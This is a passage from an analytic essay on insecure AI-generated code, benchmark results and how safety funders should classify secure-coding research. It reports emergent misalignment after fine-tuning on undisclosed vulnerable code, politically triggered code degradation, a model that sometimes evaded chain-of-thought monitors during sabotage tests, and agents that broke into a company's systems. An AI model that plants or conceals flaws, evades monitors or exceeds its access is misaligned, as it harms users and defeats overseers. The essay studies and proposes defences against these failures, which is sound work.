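| Secure, but fails a functional test | 0.3% |

The average functionality score was 0.832 and the average security score was 0.251. The functionality score is the share of the project's tests that a patch passes, so a patch that fails one test in a thousand scores 0.999 but still counts as broken in the table. The typical patch preserved most of the program's behavior but left the vulnerability in place.

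In this experiment the model knew what the user wanted and which kind of flaw to look for, so a default preference for common coding patterns is unlikely to explain its failures. It couldn't do the job under these conditions. In BRACE, the name of the weakness was almost all the help a model needed on short CyberNative tasks, but in the real Java projects used here, three quarters of the patches were vulnerable or broken even when the model had the name.

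The model's success varied by type of weakness. It fixed 45% of infinite loops (CWE-835) and 40% of flaws that let an XML file pull in outside content (CWE-611). It fixed 20% of path traversal flaws (CWE-22), 17% of cross-site scripting flaws (CWE-79) and 15% of faulty permissions (CWE-264), but none of the flaws in the broad category of improper input validation (CWE-20). Al-Maamari suggests that the easier repairs are mechanical, while validation requires knowing what counts as valid input in that application. The pattern is plausible, but each rate is based on only four to eight vulnerabilities.

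The paper goes too far when it describes security repair as an "all-or-nothing" ability that better prompts are unlikely to improve. It bases this claim on the near absence of patches that almost succeeded. But the scoring can record hardly any near misses, because an exploit either works or fails. A patch one line short of correct gets the same security score as one that changes nothing.

The model also couldn't run the exploit, read the test results or try again, as a programmer would. Al-Maamari cites another system, SAN2PATCH, that reached 79.5% on a different set of vulnerabilities by splitting the work into understanding the flaw, finding it, planning the repair and writing the patch. Some of the ability that seems missing when a model gives a single answer may therefore appear when it can work in steps. The study covers one model, so 24.8% doesn't establish the limit for the best models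 of late 2026.

### Politically sensitive prompts

A change of context can also make a model's code less secure. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), found that R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no trigger words. The researchers then added details to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The quality of the code then varied greatly, especially when the Chinese Communist Party would probably consider the details sensitive. In one case, the researchers told the model that it was writing code for an industrial control system in Tibet.

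If a programming task stays the same and only the politics around it change, any additional flaws are failures of disposition, since the model had written those programs securely before. This explains only the increase, and the 19% baseline could still be due to ignorance, neglect or both. The higher rate alone also doesn't establish the cause, which could be deliberate training or an unintended side effect of training on political topics.

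### Deliberately planted flaws

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on coding answers that contained security vulnerabilities and did not disclose them to the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. For example, GPT-4o expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two controls in which broad misalignment did not appear. One used secure code as training data, and the other used insecure code framed as educational, such as an example of a vulnerability that a user wanted for a class. Training on vulnerable code was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment. It seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant, which in the harmful version gives people dangerous code without their knowledge.

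The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues found about 20% misaligned answers on eight questions they had chosen because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open-weight models. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another language model score each model's completions. To isolate the effect of the vulnerabilities, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code.

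GPT-4o again became misaligned, with a rise of 13 percentage points on the new test and 23 on a test of deception. Among the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both training runs. They were also the only chat models in the results table with more than 200 billion parameters. Susceptibility rose with size (r = 0.67).

They also saved copies of the models during training and tested them. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of what the model had learned and avoided the wider misalignment. The researchers used the same test to pick the stopping point and to measure misalignment, which may make the result look somewhat better than it is. The models from the early stopping points could also still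 have some misalignment, but too little to show up as a significant difference.

These experiments support the concern that training a large model to hide vulnerabilities from its users can damage its behaviour far beyond programming. They don't support the idea that ordinary insecure code is a symptom of hidden hostility, because here the training caused the misalignment. Models like GPT-4o and Gemini learned from public code, where secure and insecure examples appear side by side and most mistakes are unintentional, and nobody trained them to deceive users about log injection. The educational control and the early copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 both show that a model can write a lot of vulnerable code without the wider change in behaviour.

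The early copies had learned to plant vulnerabilities and still looked normal on the test. A model's good behaviour in conversation is therefore weak evidence that a particular flaw in its code is accidental.

### How much of the failure is unused ability

The CWEval results allow a rough estimate for ordinary failures. Take the tasks that a model can do with the standard prompt but never does securely in ten attempts, and ask what share of that shortfall a different prompt recovers:

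$$
\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{func-sec@}10\text{ (new prompt)} - \text{func-sec@}10\text{ (standard)}}{\text{func@}10\text{ (standard)} - \text{func-sec@}10\text{ (standard)}} .
$$

For Qwen3.6 27B with a general reminder, this is (87.4 − 71.4) / (93.3 − 71.4), or 73%. The last row of the table gives the result of the same formula for single attempts on BaxBench.

| Model and benchmark | General reminder | Task-specific guidance |
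|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, CWEval | 0% | 39% |
| Qwen3 8B, CWEval | 38% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B, CWEval | 26% | 56% |
| Qwen3 14B, CWEval | 48% | 75% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, CWEval | 73% | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B, CWEval | 63% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B, BaxBench | 11% | 26% |

The reminder column is the safer measure of unused ability because a reminder gives the model no technical knowledge. By that measure, unused ability accounted for roughly two thirds of the two strongest models' shortfall on short functions, and half or less of the smaller models'. In whole applications, the reminder recovered only about a tenth of the shortfall, even for a model that did well on short functions.

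These figures could be too low, because a better prompt might recover more, or too high, because the reminder may work partly by helping a 2026 model recall CWEval's published solutions. Stronger commercial models probably have at least as much unused ability on short functions as the two largest open-weight models, judging by their response to the reminder on CyberNative, but that test didn't check whether their code worked.

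None of these prompting experiments breaks down its gains by type of weakness, so any division must be more tentative. Unused ability is the most likely explanation where the repair is a standard substitution the model can make in place, such as a bounded string copy or a safe YAML loader. Log injection (CWE-117), which takes one line to repair, probably belongs here too. Testing the same models with a security reminder could confirm this fairly easily.

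Models are more likely to lack the ability to write secure code when security depends on the rest of the application, such as when they must decide who may use a function, which inputs are valid, or whether a feature is sensitive because of code in another file. It is harder to tell whether a model lacks the ability when a flaw arises from a choice it makes partway through writing the code. For example, a model may know that an attacker can stall a regular expression (CWE-400) but not foresee, when it reads the request, that it will use one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that BRACE can miss such flaws for this reason and suggest a second check after the model has written the code.

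## Where secure-coding work belongs in a research portfolio

Models sometimes lack the skill to write secure code and sometimes have it but don't use it, so the work belongs partly to coding engineers and partly to safety researchers. Funders still have to decide who should pay for it. Companies and researchers already classify secure coding in several ways.

### How developers and funders classify it now

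*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety concerns the conditions in which people run AI systems, and one of its projects is "ML for patching insecure code".

In their discussion of monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues address the code that models write by default. They cite the Codex paper as evidence that models sometimes give worse answers than they are capable of giving. They also cover attackers who upload poisoned code to sites like GitHub so that models trained on it learn hidden bad behaviour.

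In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta (2024) treat insecure code as a product risk. They count a model's hacking skills as a risk to third parties, but its insecure suggestions as a risk to application developers and their users. The models they tested, including Llama 3 405B, failed 31% of the autocomplete tests for insecure code. They suggest using a guardrail such as Meta's Code Shield, which leaves much of the work of preventing insecure code to whoever deploys the model.

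Amazon funds secure coding under a safety heading. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, by Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, describes a 2025 competition that the company's Responsible AI group ran for ten university teams. Five teams built coding assistants, and the other five built bots to attack them. In each of the competition's tournaments, every bot held 200 conversations with every assistant. The bot won a conversation if the assistant helped with a cyberattack, or if it wrote Python code in which Amazon's static analyser found a flaw of at least medium severity. Assistants lost points for becoming less useful, so refusing every request was a poor strategy.

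Liu and colleagues, who built the winning assistant, call the combined goal "cybersafety". But a single score for both kinds of failure can hide which kind improved. An assistant could get better at refusing requests for malware while its ordinary code stayed just as vulnerable.

Amazon's second-year *Call for Proposals* again places the competition under "responsible and trustworthy AI". Amazon says the teams this time work on web applications that an assistant builds over several turns of conversation. Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Engaging the AI community through building, research, and shared learning* describes two dimensions of evaluation, utility and safety.

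Secure coding is less prominent in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a section called "Secure and defensive coding" in its chapter on cyber risk. The section comes under "Safeguards coverage", next to tests of vulnerability finding, so it may concern whether Anthropic's safeguards allow legitimate security work rather than how often the model writes vulnerable code by default. Neither the alignment chapter nor the capabilities chapter has a heading for secure coding.

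OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven points that OpenAI considers most important for the safety of the launch. They include hacking ability, jailbreaks, alignment and monitoring, but not the security of code that Astra writes for ordinary users. OpenAI may still test this.

### The argument for leaving it out of a safety portfolio

The case against funding secure coding as safety research runs as follows:

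1. If a property improves with general capability, scaling and commercial incentives will improve it without help from safety researchers.
2. Secure coding is such a property.
3. Safety researchers should therefore work on problems that will persist.

The part about scaling comes from the "bitter lesson" passage in Ren and colleagues' paper. The original bitter lesson is that AI research methods that make good use of more computing power outperform those tuned to a fixed amount. Ren and colleagues infer that safety researchers should anticipate the flaws that will emerge or remain in future models, and give less attention to those that scaling will probably fix. The part about commercial incentives isn't in that passage, but it is a natural addition for coding assistants because companies sell them.

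The argument has some force. Over two years, server-side request forgery (CWE-918) became rarer in every model family that Santos de Moura and colleagues followed, so a safety researcher who had spent that time working on it might have made little difference.

But the same results show that secure coding doesn't improve uniformly with capability. Models hardly improved at preventing log injection (CWE-117), and some newer models write programs that attackers can stall more easily (CWE-400). Hendrycks and colleagues say they focus on cases where greater capability can be expected to reduce safety, or where a problem will otherwise get harder. Vulnerability to stalling may fit that description, but vulnerability to forged server requests doesn't.

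Recent results for coding agents are also mixed. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports tests by Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools. With OpenAI's Codex agent, GPT-6 Astra passed the functional tests on 82.1% of tasks and the security tests on 34.1%, compared with 67.6% and 20.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a solution must work to count as secure, the secure share of working solutions rose from 30% to 42%, so security improved beyond the gain in programming skill. But the share of all tasks that ended with a working but vulnerable solution stayed at about 48%, because Astra completed more tasks.

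### More code with fewer flaws in each program

Even if every new model writes more secure code, the number of vulnerable programs can grow. Suppose the amount of AI-written code grows by a factor *g* each year, and the share of programs that are vulnerable falls by a fraction *d*. After *t* years, the number of new vulnerable programs per year is

$$
N_t = N_0\,[\,g(1-d)\,]^t .
$$

If each year the volume of code doubles and the vulnerable share falls by 20%, the number of vulnerable programs grows by a factor of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 per year. The table starts with a hypothetical one million programs, of which 30% are vulnerable.

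| Year | Programs written | Vulnerable share | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 30% | 300,000 |
| 1 | 2 million | 24% | 480,000 |
| 3 | 8 million | 15.4% | 1.2 million |
| 5 | 32 million | 9.8% | 3.1 million |

After five years, the vulnerable share measured on a benchmark would have fallen by two thirds, but people would be producing ten times as many vulnerable programs a year. If the number of programs grows by a factor of *g* each year, the share has to fall by at least 1 − 1/*g* a year to stop the increase, which is half if the number doubles. On CWEval, the share of OpenAI's programs that worked but were insecure fell by roughly a third a year between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol. That was the largest improvement of any family in the study at k = 1, but it would still be too slow to offset a yearly doubling.

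The doubling is only an assumption. Sahai and colleagues cite industry figures that AI writes about 30% of the code at large technology companies. That share can't double twice, so a second doubling would require people to produce more software overall. Some of the vulnerable programs also replace human-written ones that would have had flaws of their own, so the harm to count is only what they add beyond those flaws.

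Later models may be able to repair old code, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, which would make waiting less harmful. In the repair experiment on Java projects, only a quarter of the patches were both secure and functional, which suggests that this won't be easy. Attackers can also exploit a flaw before anyone fixes it.

In the example, a project that brought each year's improvement forward by one year would cut the number of new vulnerable programs by 20% every year, even though scaling would eventually have produced the same gains. So work on a problem that scaling will solve can still be worth funding, but its value depends on how much time it saves. A funder should compare that value with the value of work on problems that scaling would never solve.

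### What buyers can see

Commercial incentives are probably weaker for security than for function, because vulnerabilities are hard to see, and buyers who can't tell a secure coding assistant from an insecure one have little reason to pay more for the secure one. Sahai and colleagues point out that coding assistants also bring in users who may lack the experience to catch vulnerabilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue more generally that economic incentives won't be enough, because competing companies often put low costs and an early launch ahead of safety. Their example is Boeing, which made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Plane crashes are public, and investigators can trace them to a design. A company whose customer data leaks may never learn that a coding assistant wrote the faulty function, so the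 assistant's developer has even less economic incentive than Boeing had to prevent the fault.

Some buyers are better informed. Large companies employ security specialists who can test an assistant before they buy it, and published scores such as Veracode's give smaller companies some guidance. OpenAI has also greatly improved its models' security scores on CWEval, though outsiders can't tell whether customers asked for this. A survey of how companies choose their coding assistants would be better evidence than this reasoning.

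Better information would not fix the whole problem, because much of the harm falls on people who didn't choose the assistant. Making software companies liable for leaks, which is a job for lawmakers and courts, would give them a stronger reason to demand secure code. Markets supply too little security, but that alone doesn't show that AI safety funders should pay for it.

Research could still make regulation easier. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that regulators can set higher and more specific standards once researchers have produced ready-made solutions. For secure coding, one such solution could be a test that scores function and security separately, which a regulator or a large buyer could require.

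### Flaws in AI developers' own systems

Insecure code could also undermine other safety work. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI systems run alongside ordinary software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that software could take control of the AI. Some models may be too dangerous to release, and keeping them private only works if the computers storing them are secure.

As a precaution, OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of its Astra model, restricts access to them and monitors all use of the model with tools. It also tightened its controls on training and testing after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. If engineers at AI companies use coding assistants to build such controls, a path traversal flaw (CWE-22) in the generated code could expose files that the controls should protect.

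The programs that store, run and monitor powerful models are few compared with all the code that assistants write, but a single flaw in one of them could do far more damage. This supports a narrow project to review those programs carefully. The developers should pay for most of it because they own the systems. Safety funders could pay for independent audits or for tools that several developers can share.

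### Other funders and the risk of helping attackers

Software security is already an industry. Companies like Veracode and Endor Labs sell testing tools, and OpenSSF publishes secure-coding rules. AI developers also give their strongest models to defenders. Anthropic provides Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that protect critical software, through Project Glasswing. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a market analyst's commentary, lists similar programmes at OpenAI and Google. Because this work already has so much other funding, a safety grant for another code scanner would probably add little.

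These programmes mainly help experts defend software and don't directly change what an assistant writes for a user who never mentions security. Research on that default behaviour is therefore more likely to need outside funding than research on vulnerability scanning, although the companies that train the models could change the behaviour most easily.

Security research can also help attackers. A model that can avoid a weakness in its own code may be able to detect it in somebody else's. OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability as Critical, the level at which a model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

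Avoiding secure-coding research would probably not keep cyber skills from attackers. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and thinks its cyber skills probably came from general capability gains. Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are also partly separate skills. Opus 5 is better than its predecessor at finding them but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic lets every user search source code for flaws but blocks searching compiled programs for them, because attackers use that technique more often.

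Hendrycks and colleagues recommend techniques that are clearly defensive, because attack and defence may become less symmetrical as attacks get cheaper. A safer default in a library gives attackers almost no help. A system that writes working attacks to test web applications, as AutoBaxBuilder does, is more useful to them, so researchers should be more careful about what they release.

Attackers' growing skill also makes each remaining flaw more dangerous. A vulnerability that nobody would have found in 2022 may be easy for a model to find now. If the chance that someone exploits each flaw doubles while the number of flaws falls by 40%, the expected number of exploited flaws rises by 20%. Defenders can use the same models, so the outcome depends partly on who searches a program first.

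### Who should pay for what

The table sets out the consequences if models write insecure code mainly because they lack skill, mainly because they don't use the skill they have, or for both reasons.

| Main cause | Who should fund the work | Projects that count as differential safety progress | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill (a capability) | Model developers' coding teams, their customers and the security industry | Secure library defaults; protection of AI developers' own systems | Joint score, with an estimate of how many vulnerable programs people put into use |
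| Unused skill (a disposition) | Model developers, with safety funders paying for independent tests | Secure code without a reminder; honest disclosure of known weaknesses | Conditional security on shared tasks, with and without a reminder |
| Both | Developers for general skill; safety funders for blind spots and concealed flaws; security foundations for libraries | Fixes for persistent blind spots; honest disclosure; detection of planted flaws; secure library defaults | Conditional vulnerability rate for each weakness, beside the functional rate, with and without a reminder |

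The evidence on unused ability fits the last row best, since a security reminder helped much more on short functions than in whole applications. Prompts and changes to default behaviour are therefore likely to help with small, familiar operations. Larger applications may need models that reason better about how the parts fit together, which coding teams are already trying to build.

Classifying a failure as a disposition doesn't by itself justify spending safety money on it. If one sentence in the prompt fixes the failure, the developer can add that sentence quickly and easily. Outside funders can usefully pay for a public test that shows whether the developer has done so. Research on a skill that every model lacks, by contrast, may deserve a grant if the skill hasn't improved over several model generations and nobody else is working on it.

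A claim of differential safety progress needs a metric that separates security from programming skill. Ren and colleagues observe that in ordinary computer systems people can usually tell security improvements from performance improvements, and worry that the two are harder to separate in AI. They are easier to separate in secure coding because researchers can test each program for function and security separately.

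### Persistent blind spots

A project on blind spots would start with weaknesses that have not become rarer over several releases, such as log injection. Researchers would give each model the same tasks with three prompts: one that doesn't mention security, one with a general reminder, and one that names the weakness.

If a reminder about security is enough for the model to write secure code, the model has the skill, and its developer can change its default behaviour. If the model needs the name of the weakness, it can write the repair but doesn't foresee the problem, so training should teach it to recognise the situations where the weakness arises. If even the name doesn't help, the model probably lacks the skill, but researchers should also try hints about the repair before concluding this, because a single prompt can fail for other reasons.

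The list of blind spots would need regular revision. Ren and colleagues describe safety properties as a changing set of goals, where scaling will solve some problems while new ones emerge. A funder could drop a weakness once new models avoid it without special help, and add one when newer models do worse on it than older ones, as several did on uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400).

MITRE catalogues hundreds of weaknesses, which limits how much can be achieved by fixing them one at a time. A technique that ties security to scale, as Ren and colleagues recommend, would make later models more secure without further work. Teaching a model to look for untrusted input in any program might do that, but teaching it to remove line breaks from log messages probably would not. A blind-spot project should therefore test its models on weaknesses absent from the training data.

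### Honest disclosure

A model sometimes has a good reason to write insecure code, such as when the user wants a quick prototype, but it can still say which protections are missing. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for a program that sends email and adds "Ensure security measures are not considered". The model they trained refuses. For someone who is only experimenting, it would be more useful to write the simple program and warn the user not to put it online without specific changes.

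A disclosure test needs two rates. Let *w* be the share of vulnerable working programs for which the model gives an accurate warning, and *u* the share of secure working programs for which it gives a false one. With *f* for the functional rate and *v* for the conditional vulnerability rate, as before,

$$
\text{undisclosed vulnerability rate} = f\,v\,(1-w) .
$$

Suppose 90% of a model's programs work, 40% of those are vulnerable, and the model warns about three quarters of the vulnerable ones (*w* = 0.75). The user then receives an undisclosed flaw in 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 9% of requests. A model could reduce this rate to zero by warning about every program, but then its warnings wouldn't help the user identify the vulnerable ones, so the false-warning rate (*u*) also matters. If the model in this example warns about 10% of the secure programs (*u* = 0.10), about five in six of its warnings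 are correct, compared with two in five if it warned about every program.

The researcher should then show the model its own program in a new conversation and ask it to look for vulnerabilities. If the model finds a flaw that it didn't mention when it delivered the code, it may have known about the flaw and failed to disclose it. If it can't find the flaw, it probably didn't know about it. Some models might notice a flaw only when asked, so the comparison can't prove that a model knowingly withheld it. As in any test of recognition, some of the programs should be secure.

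This project can reasonably be considered safety research because it examines whether a model describes its work honestly. The alignment chapter of Anthropic's card for Opus 5 already includes tests for overconfidence and for uncritical reporting of flawed results. The card also reports a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. A test of security warnings would fit alongside these tests.

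Warnings only help if somebody reads them. Users who can't judge code may ignore them, and a coding agent may work for hours without a person watching. Agents could record known weaknesses in a file that a reviewer must approve before the software goes into use. Researchers should test whether the model writes this record and whether people fix more flaws when they have it.

### Detection of planted flaws

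Sabotage is a different failure from ordinary insecure code, but accidental flaws make sabotage harder to detect. A reviewer who finds hundreds of missing checks has little reason to suspect that the model left one of them out on purpose.

Suppose that out of every 1,000 programs, 300 contain an accidental flaw and one contains a planted flaw. A detector that catches 90% of both kinds and never flags secure code would flag about 271 programs, and roughly one in 300 of those would contain the planted flaw. If better models cut the number of accidental flaws to 30, the same detector would flag about 28 programs, and about one in 31 would contain the planted flaw. Investigators could then examine every flagged program. Ordinary progress in secure coding would therefore help investigators find sabotage, even if it came entirely from greater capability.

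Astra's system card shows why it matters to inspect the code itself. Developers monitor models partly by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when asked to carry out sabotage tasks. The tests were artificial, and researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In other alignment tests, Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

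Researchers need to know where the flaws are to test a detector. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest testing detection methods by implanting hidden behaviour in models, with some researchers attacking and others auditing. The same design suits code. One team could use a model to add subtle flaws to real projects, while another tries to find them without knowing which projects the first team changed.

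The test should report results for planted and accidental flaws separately, because a scanner that catches common mistakes may miss a flaw designed to evade it. Safety funders have a stronger reason to pay for work on detecting planted flaws than for ordinary scanning, because a model hiding a flaw can adapt to the detector.

### Secure library defaults

Changing a library's default, where possible, takes fewer resources than any other project. On CWEval, a safe default in the JavaScript YAML library was enough to prevent unsafe deserialization (CWE-502). Such a default also makes code safer when it is written by people or by old models that developers no longer update.

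This is a clear case of differential progress, since it makes programs safer without making any model more capable. The correlation test would hardly detect it, though, so a funder who looked only for lower correlations would miss the gain. If a new default made every model's code more secure by the same amount, the models' ranking would stay the same, and so would the capabilities correlation.

Library maintainers and security foundations are best placed to run this work. A safety funder could help by giving maintainers a list of the unsafe functions models use most often, or by paying for the maintainers' time. Changing a default can break programs that rely on the old behaviour, so maintainers may need to add the safe version alongside the unsafe one, then phase the unsafe one out. Models will keep copying older examples from their training data unless the library rejects the unsafe call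 or the developer puts the safe function in the prompt.

Defaults can't help with flaws that depend on an application's purpose. For example, no library can come with the right rule for which employees may read a company's salary records. The developer has to state such rules, and the model has to apply them everywhere in the program.
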